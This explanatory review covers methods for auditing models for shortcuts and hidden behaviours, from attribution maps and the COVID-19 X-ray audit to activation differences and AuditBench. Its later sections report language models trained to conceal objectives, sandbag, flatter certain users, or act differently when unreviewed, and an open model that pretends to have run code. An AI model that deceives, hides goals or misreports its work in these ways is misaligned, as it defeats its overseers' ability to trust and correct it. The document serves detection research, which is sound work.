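The simplest attribution map uses the gradient of the score instead of the gradient of the training error. Software holds the weights fixed and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the score. In the two-input model with weights (3, 4), the gradient is 3 for the lungs and 4 for the border for every patient. The border's gradient is 4 even if the X-ray has no dark border and the border added nothing to the score. A gradient shows what the model is sensitive to, which can differ from what produced a particular answer.

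Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give its basic condition, which is that the relevances R of all the input values must add up to the model's output:

Σ Rₚ = f(x)

The software works backwards from the output one layer at a time. In the simplest version, each neuron j passes its relevance back to the inputs or neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

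Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the value of input or neuron i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to neuron j. Suppose a small network has the inputs lungs = 1 and border = 2, and adds up two hidden neurons to get its score:

A = max(0, 2 × lungs + border) = 4

B = max(0, 2 × border − lungs) = 3

score = A + B = 7

1. A contributed 4 to the score and B contributed 3, so these are their relevances.
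2. Half of A's value came from the lungs and half from the border, so A passes 2 to each.
3. B's value is 4 from the border minus 1 from the lungs, so B passes 4 to the border and −1 to the lungs.
4. The lungs end up with a relevance of 1 and the border with 6, which add up to 7.

For an image, the software computes the relevance of every pixel and colours the pixels accordingly. In this small network, the result is the same as multiplying each input by its gradient. Large networks usually need modified rules, because the simple rule divides by sums that can be close to zero.

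### Sorting thousands of maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a pretrained network they had fine-tuned on these photographs. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. On some horse pictures, however, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's answer but barely changed the network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

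People had used this dataset for years without noticing the tags. Finding them with maps still required someone to look at the right map, so the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis to sort the maps automatically. It shrinks the maps, measures how similar they are, and groups the similar ones. The number of groups is estimated from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these similarities. If the maps formed four groups with nothing in common, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero, so a large gap after the fourth smallest eigenvalue suggests that the model uses four strategies.

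For the older classifier's horse pictures, the analysis found four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also exposed a shortcut in the fine-tuned network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network required square inputs, so software had padded the edges of the photographs. On pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

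Attribution maps can reveal signals that nobody suspected, as they did with the padding. But the software only grouped the maps. A person still had to work out what each group had in common and decide that padding is irrelevant to aeroplanes.

### Shortcut groups in vision models

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, try to separate the shortcut from the task signal before grouping the maps. Their method requires the auditor to name an attribute, such as the patient's sex, but not to know where it shows in the image or which images it affects. It uses three networks of the same design:

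- the network under audit;
- a reference network, trained for the same task on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated;
- an attribute network, trained on the same balanced data to predict the attribute.

For every test image, the software makes an attribution map for each network, divides it into a grid, and ranks the cells. It then uses linear fits on the reference network's ranks to predict the ranks of the audited network and the attribute network, and subtracts the predictions. If the remainders are correlated, the audited network emphasises the places that reveal the attribute more than the task alone would explain. Multiplying the two standardised remainders in each cell shows which cells produce the correlation. A parallel calculation gives a map for the task. The software then looks for eight patterns that recur across the images, and treats each image as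 a mixture of them.

The researchers fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on five datasets in which they had linked an attribute to the label. In CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, 90% of the training images with fluid around the lungs showed women, compared with 10% of those without. The shortcut patterns concentrated on the breast shadow and areas below the lungs, and the task patterns on the lungs. For hair colour in CelebA, the shortcut patterns fell mostly on the lower part of the image, around the clothing, and the task patterns on the hair.

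To test whether the groups help an auditor find errors, the researchers split a balanced test set in half. They used one half to estimate an error rate for each pattern, then ranked the images in the other half by risk. The table shows the percentage of errors that fell in the riskiest fifth of the images. A random fifth would contain about 20%.

| Dataset and suspected attribute | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
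|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| CheXpert, sex | 57.1% | 40.2% |
| Waterbirds, background | 48.1% | 73.8% |
| Camelyon17, medical centre | 43.4% | 46.2% |
| ISIC 2019, source of the image | 40.2% | 31.5% |

The vision transformer was 87.2% accurate on CelebA, so it made about 64 errors on 500 images. An auditor who checked the riskiest 100 images would find about 41 of those errors, a rate of 41%, compared with 6% among the other 400. For ResNet-50 on ISIC 2019, the same calculation gives 32% and 17%.

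This saves an auditor a lot of work, but it doesn't prove that the highlighted areas caused the errors. Covering the cells with the highest shortcut contribution narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups for some networks and widened it for others. The method was also weaker on the two datasets whose attribute is the source of the image. Differences in stain, scanner or resolution affect the whole image, so a map of locations can't isolate them.

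### Naming a shortcut in sound

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, describe a method that gives the auditor words instead of maps. They trained small classifiers on a frozen, pretrained audio encoder to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each target sound, they built one dataset in which another sound always accompanied it, such as laughter with applause, and one in which that sound was absent. The method then works as follows:

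1. Software divides a clip into segments of a tenth of a second, masks different combinations of them, and records how the classifier's output changes.
2. A simple model learns to predict the output from which segments are masked. The segments it relies on most are the important ones.
3. The software silences everything except the most important tenth of the clip.
4. Six audio-language models, which take sound and answer in text, describe what is left.
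5. A language model reads the descriptions of 30 clips per class and lists concepts that recur in that class but not in the others.
6. A concept stays on the list if it came from at least three of the six audio models.

The researchers tested each classifier with and without the accompanying sound to find out which ones had learned the shortcut. Balanced accuracy fell significantly for every pair except dogs and clocks.

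| Target and accompanying sound | Accuracy with the sound | Accuracy without it | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" only |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None, and no shortcut learned |

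The method named three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, wind, it gave "continuous sound", which was too vague to count, though an auditor who listened to the clips might have recognised it. None of the accompanying sounds appeared on the lists for the five classifiers trained without them, so by the researchers' standard there were no false alarms. But the list for applause included "explosion", which was probably misidentified clapping, and "beep", perhaps from music that the silencing had cut short. An auditor who didn't know the right answer would have had to investigate both.

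The method found three of four learned shortcuts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The researchers also tried several thresholds for silencing the clips but report detailed results for only one, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

### When the auditor does not know what to look for

Researchers who demonstrate attribution maps usually know which signal they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know the signal in advance. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of each of three image datasets: hand X-rays for estimating age, knee X-rays for arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. A network counted as relying on a signal if adding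 it to other images changed the network's answer to the class with the planted signal more than 85% of the time. A network counted as clean if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

Four kinds of attribution map highlighted the tag when the network relied on it and the image contained it. When the image had no tag, the maps gave little indication that the network relied on it. Maps of these untagged images did differ between networks that relied on the tag and networks that did not, often considerably, but an auditor has no clean copy of the network for comparison. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur.

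The maps also gave false positives. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, networks that relied on the tag scored 0.71 and networks that ignored it scored 0.76. With the other three methods, networks that relied on the tag scored only slightly higher than those that ignored it, such as 0.79 against 0.77 for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The difference was clearer on the hand X-rays, at 0.67 against 0.46 for the same method. A bright tag on an attribution map is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network relies on the tag.

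The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how strongly a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, affects a class. Influence functions identify the training images that most affected a prediction.

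| Explanation shown | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants rejected the faulty classifier only when they had both a warning and TCAV. SmoothGrad and TCAV did make unwarned participants more doubtful of the faulty classifier, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3 while the clean classifier's stayed at 4. Influence functions made them equally doubtful of both.

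Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They replaced the human participant with a trained classifier that takes one explanation and predicts whether the network it explains relies on a shortcut. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that didn't, and kept 30 of each for testing. On a dataset of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with attribution maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. It often did well even on images without the signal, where Adebayo and colleagues had found the maps least helpful.

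So the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. This doesn't yet give an auditor a usable tool, because the classifier learned from 70 networks that had the shortcut it was meant to detect, and an auditor who could supply those networks would already know the signal. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on people with newer methods. The audio study comes closest to such a test, since its software received no hint about the accompanying sound. But the researchers knew which concept to look for when they read the lists, and the clips that the software explained contained the sound.

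### Reading the last layer in words

An auditor can examine the trained weights directly, without needing revealing examples. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) does this with encoders such as CLIP, which places images and words in the same embedding space. A picture of a fire truck and the words "fire truck" get similar embeddings, so the weights for a class can start as the embedding of its name.

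The researchers then train this last layer on the new dataset, and the weights drift towards whatever helps to predict the class. To find out what that was, they extract phrases from captions of the training images, remove those that describe any of the classes, and give each remaining phrase c a score for each class k:

score = wₖ·c − (the smallest w·c for any class)

Suppose "firemen" has a product of 0.30 with the fire truck weights and 0.05 with the weights of the least similar class, while "sky" has 0.30 and 0.28. Their scores are 0.25 and 0.02, so only "firemen" becomes a candidate. The subtraction removes phrases that are similar to every class.

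When the researchers applied the method to ImageNet, it returned "firemen" as a candidate signal for fire trucks. To test this, they generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised the bird in every picture without firemen but in only 5.3% of those with them, and it labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen as fire trucks. Nearly all the errors were fire trucks, and the difficulty of recognising a bird behind people wouldn't explain that. ImageNet's own test pictures are unlikely to include a peafowl among firemen, so searching the model's mistakes on them would probably have missed this.

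The method can find only signals that are described in the captions. A captioning model would naturally mention firemen in a photograph, but it would be unlikely to mention a slightly darker border or the grain left by resizing software.

### Subtracting the base model

With language models, the auditor often has something that Adebayo and colleagues' participants lacked: the same model before the fine-tuning that introduced the signal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on the same text and subtract their activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer for each token. At token position j, the difference is

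δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base)

They average this difference over 10,000 passages of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning data, at the middle layer and separately for each of the first five tokens. This works because training on examples that all share a property can make a model represent that property whatever text it is processing. Averaging cancels the differences that depend on the passage and leaves the constant part.

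The auditor can read the average difference or steer with it. To read it, the auditor inserts it into the model's activations while the model completes a prompt that repeats words, then checks which word the model produces. To steer, the auditor adds a multiple of it to the activations at every token while the model answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning added.

One test model had gone through subliminal learning, so its fine-tuning data contained only numbers. These hid a preference for cats that was easy to find in the model's activations. Reading the difference between its activations before and after fine-tuning produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cats.

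The researchers repeated this on 33 models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six were broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, six had learned to hide a word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats. A GPT-5 agent tried to work out from the results what each model had learned. Another model graded each of the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject.

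| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions and no activation results | 39% | 1% |

The method is much better at identifying the subject of the fine-tuning data than its details. When the data contained a false fact about baking, the agent could tell that the data concerned cakes more easily than it could recover the wrong oven temperature. The subject alone may be enough of a lead for finding a spurious signal. If the difference for a model fine-tuned on financial advice produced political words, the auditor would know to test for a political signal.

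Removing the average difference from the activations made three models worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data, but made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. The researchers conclude that the trace is a form of overfitting to data that all resemble one another. Adding one unrelated document for every ten in the fine-tuning set reduced the trace considerably, and when the number of unrelated documents equaled the number in the fine-tuning set, the agents could no longer identify the subject. Training on a broad range of conversations left little or no trace.

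A missing trace is therefore poor evidence that a model learned nothing unwanted. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed ordinary conversation into the training data, ordinary questions no longer revealed their models' misalignment. The mixing might also weaken the trace in the activations, though nobody seems to have tried the subtraction on those models.

### Sparse autoencoders and blind audits

As in the encoder that mixed lungs and border, a single number in an activation rarely corresponds to one concept. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a small network that turns an activation h into a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from them. A typical training loss is

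‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The squared error keeps the features informative, and the penalty, with strength λ, keeps most of them switched off. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Wang and colleagues found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o in this way.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a blind exercise to test whether such tools work when the auditor doesn't know the answer. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training rewarded its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones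 that were deliberately underperforming.

People can take part in a blind exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to audit. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from sample conversations. All were then trained not to admit to it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

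With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. They used another language model to write many unusual prompts at once:

- Raw text for the model to continue, without the format of a conversation, raised success to 58.0%.
- Having the model write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%.
- Forcing the first words of the model's answer raised it to 51.6%.

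Having a fine-tuned model write the user's messages can reveal a hidden cue because the model may reproduce details of the users in its training data. One model that flattered Anthropic researchers had been trained on conversations in which the user was one. When it wrote the user's side, it produced people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested whether that affected the answers. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on models trained from conversations, whereas it rarely did with chat alone. The same prompts might expose the cue in a model that misbehaves only when a question looks like code.

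Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. For one model that was hostile to AI regulation, features about governance and criticism of government raised the agent's success from one of 16 runs to eight, but the automated methods for continuing text and forcing first words each succeeded in 15. For a model that cheated on coding tests, features about the input and output formats of programming contests appeared, but the agent still failed to guess the cheating. Such clues are useful only to an investigator who can turn them into a hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as agents become more capable.

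These results for internal access are much worse than the 91% that Minder and colleagues report, but differences between the studies could explain the gap. None of the internal tools in AuditBench subtracted the base model's activations. The AuditBench models trained on sample conversations were also trained on an equal number of ordinary ones, and at that proportion the traces Minder and colleagues measured became too weak to use. Minder and colleagues also gave a grade of 2 for a rough idea of the subject, whereas AuditBench required the behaviour itself to be identified.

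The models hardest to audit had learned from conversations and then received a stronger form of training against confession. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A failed audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviours. Most developers whose models pick up a spurious signal by accident won't have trained them to hide it, so those models may be easier to audit.

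### Retraining the model to expose a behaviour

An auditor with a guess about the behaviour can also see how easily the model relearns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune a model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a small, random share of the LoRA weights to change. Their idea is that a model which already has the behaviour in some context needs only a small adjustment to show it everywhere. They measure

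R = (behaviour after training a fraction of the weights) / (behaviour after training all of them)

If too many weights can change, every model learns the behaviour. If too few can, none does.

The researchers first trained five small models to misbehave only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack couldn't distinguish these models from clean ones. After limited fine-tuning with 5% of the weights, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its clean counterpart. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from their base model, using examples only related to the hidden behaviour. But the researchers chose those seven partly because their behaviour was clear, so this test was easier than the whole benchmark.

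A more natural case was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes pretends to have run code. Other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered this. With 5% of the LoRA weights, R was 0.64 for pretending to run code and 0 for two behaviours the search had not found (lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs). Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also can't suggest a behaviour the auditor hasn't thought of, so it is best suited to checking leads from the other methods.

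### Who can use these methods

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Attribution maps, sorted into groups | The weights, and images that contain the signal |
| Shortcut groups | The weights, a suspected attribute, and balanced, labelled data for training two more networks |
| Masking and describing sounds | The model's scores for altered clips, and clips that contain the signal |
| Reading the last layer in words | The fine-tuning data, and an encoder that also embeds words |
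| Activation differences | The activations of the fine-tuned and base models, and any ordinary text |
| Sparse autoencoders | The activations, and an autoencoder trained for that model |
| Automated prompting | Queries to the model, including control over the format of the prompt |
| Limited fine-tuning | The ability to train a chosen share of the weights, and examples of the suspected behaviour |

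A hospital that buys a finished classifier can usually use only the masking approach, adapted to images. Even this requires the product to accept altered images and return a score. Developers who fine-tune an open model on their own computers can use nearly all of the methods, but those who use a hosted service may be unable to read the activations of the model they paid to train. Kane and colleagues suggest that such services could offer limited fine-tuning, which would let customers and outside auditors check for a suspected behaviour without receiving the weights.

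## Testing whether a model relies on a given signal

Attribution maps, activation differences and automated prompting give an auditor a list of candidate signals, such as a ruler, a hospital or a political slant. The auditor then has to test whether the model's answers depend on any of them.

### A signal can be present without being used

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's embeddings. It can show that the embeddings contain a signal, but not that the model uses it. Suppose an encoder outputs one number for the lungs and one for the border, and the last layer gives them weights of 3 and 0. A probe could read the border from the second number, but darkening the border would not change the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that an embedding may hold information from earlier processing that later layers never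 use. To test whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the output changes.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, measured how much networks that encode a signal equally well can differ in their reliance on it. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, using one training set in which patients with fluid were on average 11 years older than those without, and another in which the ages were balanced. They also gave each network a second output that predicted age, and varied how strongly this output influenced training, so that some networks encoded age well and others badly. They then compared networks trained on the two sets whose embeddings could be used to predict age equally well, to within about nine years. Performance differed by an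 average of 1.6% per decade of patient age after balanced training and by 47% after unbalanced training.

Brown and colleagues tested for a shortcut by checking whether networks that encode age less well are also fairer across ages. In the unbalanced data they were, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between the error in predicting age and the unfairness. In the balanced data the correlation was not significant. A skin disease model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, but its correlation of −0.18 was not significant (p = 0.07), so they concluded that a shortcut was not the cause. That conclusion is shaky, because they had counted a correlation of −0.22 in the original X-ray data as evidence of a shortcut.

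Language models can also fail to use information they contain. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model chose the wrong answer from a large set of candidates. A probe on the last layer recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

A model can also rely on a signal that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. It replaced activations at chosen positions with activations from another image and checked whether the answer changed. In the middle layers, the answer changed even though probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions of the objects, but replacing those activations had no effect on the answer.

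*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests for use by deleting information from the embedding. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the procedure in four steps:

1. Check that the model contains the information.
2. Remove it and see whether the model does worse at its task.
3. Remove the same amount of random information and check that this does less harm.
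4. Put the original information back and check that performance recovers.

The third step is needed as a control because almost any damage to an embedding can make a model worse. Image edits need the same kind of control.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What a positive result shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from the suspected signal alone | A shortcut was available in the data | Whether the model learned it |
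| Compare results by subgroup | The model does worse on some group | Why it does worse |
| Test on other sources | The model does worse elsewhere | Which change caused the drop |
| Test on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer | The model's errors match the shortcut | Whether the cases are also hard for other reasons |
| Edit the signal and compare with random edits | The output depends on the signal in those images | How often the signal decides an answer in practice |

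The first test needs no access to the model. Examples are the rule based only on hospital, which had an AUC of 0.86, and the classifier that saw only the second sentence of each SNLI pair. Comparisons between datasets must account for training set size, because a larger training set makes any classifier look better. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), which introduces a Hebrew inference dataset, therefore trains its one-sentence classifiers on 1,900 examples per label from each dataset.

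Sometimes no one has labelled the suspected signal. For image contrast and sharpness, Zhang and colleagues solved this by training networks to detect each one. They took 46,894 X-rays with no finding of disease, divided them at random, and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could not have learned anything about COVID-19. They then checked each network on a COVID-19 dataset. Its AUC was about 0.5 when the positive and negative images did not differ in the signal, and 1 after they had added a difference. On the public compilation whose COVID-19 model had failed at outside hospitals, the sharpness network separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast network with 0.81. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

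Subgroup results are most useful when each group is defined by both the signal and the label. In the 4,000 X-rays, the border-only classifier is right on 95% of images with either type of border, so comparing its accuracy on dark and light borders doesn't show that it relies on them. But it misclassifies every image of a healthy patient with a dark border and every image of a sick patient with a light one.

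The result of a test also depends on the measure used. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 299 chest X-ray models on data from two hospitals. None had a significant difference in AUC between races at either hospital, but the false positive rate differed significantly in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other. As with the pen marks, higher scores for a whole group cause more false positives at a shared threshold without changing the ranking within the group.

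Such a gap does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work in which X-ray models missed more disease in Black patients. The difference tended to disappear once researchers accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

Results on external tests vary widely. Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained a network on COVID-19 images from Germany and pneumonia images from the NIH, all cropped to the area around the lungs. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. A score below 0.5 suggests that some signals the network relied on led it to the wrong diagnosis on images from the other sources. By contrast, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, includes a prostate cancer detector whose score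 fell only from 0.95 to 0.91 and a chest scan classifier whose score fell from 0.91 to 0.90.

For text, *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) recommends testing on at least one other dataset and controlling for length, because text length can predict the label in datasets of fake news and sarcasm. Testing on a second dataset with the same difference in length would not show whether a model relies on it.

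### Test sets in which the shortcut fails

The sentence about the lawyer near the judge, which BERT tended to misread, comes from a test set called HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes it as 30,000 examples generated from templates. They target three faulty rules, which *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) lists as follows:

- **Lexical overlap:** a sentence implies anything made from its own words. But "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge".
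- **Subsequence:** a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, such as "the judge slept" in the sentence about the lawyer.
- **Constituent:** a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. But "if the judge slept, the lawyer left" does not imply "the judge slept".

The rules give the right answer in half of the examples and the wrong one in the other half, so a model that always follows them scores 50%, as does one that always answers "not implied". BERT's failure in 2019 was informative because the model did well on ordinary test data but was wrong on most of the examples where the rules fail.

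Researchers still use HANS, although the overall score can be hard to interpret. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) removed training examples in which high word overlap went with the label "implied" or a negation went with "contradicted". A model given standard training on the rest scored 54.3% on HANS, and one trained with the paper's method scored 71.9%. The first model's low score could have causes other than continued reliance on word overlap. The model was weak in general, scoring only 58.9% on ordinary test data. The filtering had also left mostly examples in which high overlap went with "not implied", which could have taught the model the opposite rule. Separate scores for the two halves of HANS would distinguish these explanations.

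### Editing images: the COVID-19 audit

In 2020 many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) audited such networks with several of the tests above. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, developers had usually published instructions instead of trained models, so the researchers had to rebuild a representative network and train many variants of it.

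The researchers fine-tuned all the layers of a DenseNet-121 that started with ImageNet weights. They used two datasets. For the first, they followed the usual practice of the time and combined 112,120 negative images from the NIH with 408 images, most of them positive, from the GitHub collection that Kauffmann and colleagues later used. The second combined 96,270 negative images from PadChest, which came from one hospital in Valencia, with 1,596 positive images from BIMCV, which came from several hospitals in the same region.

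DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the first dataset had an average AUC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset and 0.76 on images from the second. Their margin over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, therefore fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.26. For networks trained on the second dataset, the AUC fell from 0.995 on that dataset to 0.70 on the first.

The researchers tested two other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learning irrelevant details, showed a similar drop. The label might also have meant different things in the two datasets, since many GitHub images came from publications and probably showed visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19.

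The researchers then made attribution maps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the markers for the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. To check the maps, they replaced the 10% of pixels rated most important in each of 100 images. This changed the output more than replacing random pixels did.

To look for differences that the maps had missed, they trained a generative network called CycleGAN. One part, G, learns to turn negative images into positive-looking ones, and another, F, learns the reverse. Two more networks try to tell the generated images from real ones, and G and F learn to fool them. Training also penalises the distance

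‖F(G(x)) − x‖

so that converting an image x there and back should restore it. This discourages G from making changes unrelated to the difference between the classes. G did make the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The audited networks usually assigned the altered images to the new class.

CycleGAN had made all the changes at once, so it was still unclear which of them mattered. The researchers therefore edited one feature at a time by hand. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, and in another negative image they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in positive images. The outputs are log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of COVID-19. The last two columns of the table convert them to probabilities.

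| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | About 1 in a million | 50% |
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative image | −11.24 | −4.77 | About 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

Any edit might disturb a network, so DeGrave and colleagues repeated each one with 1,000 random patches of the same size. If r of the n random edits have a larger effect than the real one, the p-value is

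p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

For the positive image, p was 1/1,001, or about 0.001, so no random patch had a larger effect than the marker. For each of the other two edits, p was 0.005, so four random patches had a larger effect.

This is strong evidence that the network's output depends on the markers and on the position of the shoulders. But only one of these three edits brought the probability near the other class. The positive image stayed clearly positive without its marker, so the output must also have depended on other features of the image, whether real signs of disease or further shortcuts. Results for single images also can't show how often a marker determines the diagnosis. To measure that, an auditor would have to edit a representative sample of images and count the changed diagnoses.

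### Why a second dataset from one region did not help

DeGrave and colleagues expected the Spanish dataset to contain fewer shortcuts, since both classes came from the same region. But the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods. The published characteristics of the four collections show two of the resulting differences:

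| | NIH (negative) | GitHub (mostly positive) | PadChest (negative) | BIMCV (positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays taken from front to back | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
| Images of women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |

Most chest X-rays pass from back to front while the patient stands. Staff often use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand, so it was much more common in the Spanish positive images. A rule that called every front-to-back image positive would have an AUC of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.581 − 0.047) = 0.77 on the Spanish data. In the first dataset (the NIH and GitHub images), the view was less common in positive images, so the same rule would have an AUC of about 0.43. A network that learned this rule from the Spanish data would therefore do worse than guessing on the first dataset.

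When Zhang and colleagues compared positive images from the Valencian hospitals with negative ones from the same hospitals and months, their sharpness and contrast networks scored 0.47 and 0.56, close to chance. This suggests that pairing the positive images with PadChest created at least part of the problem, though it doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

The patient's sex is a different kind of signal, because an external test would not expose a network's reliance on it. In both datasets, men were more common among the positive images than the negative ones, by about eight percentage points. A rule that called every man positive would therefore have an AUC of about 0.54 on each. (This assumes that everyone not recorded as a woman is a man, and counts all the GitHub images as positive.) A network using this rule would score above chance on the external test without recognising the disease.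 DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that networks can carry such signals from one dataset to the other. Networks trained on one dataset to identify a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher on the other.

They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The networks lost about half of their performance on external data, and shortcuts that hold in both datasets could explain some of the rest. The inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how much of the remaining 0.26 came from such shortcuts.

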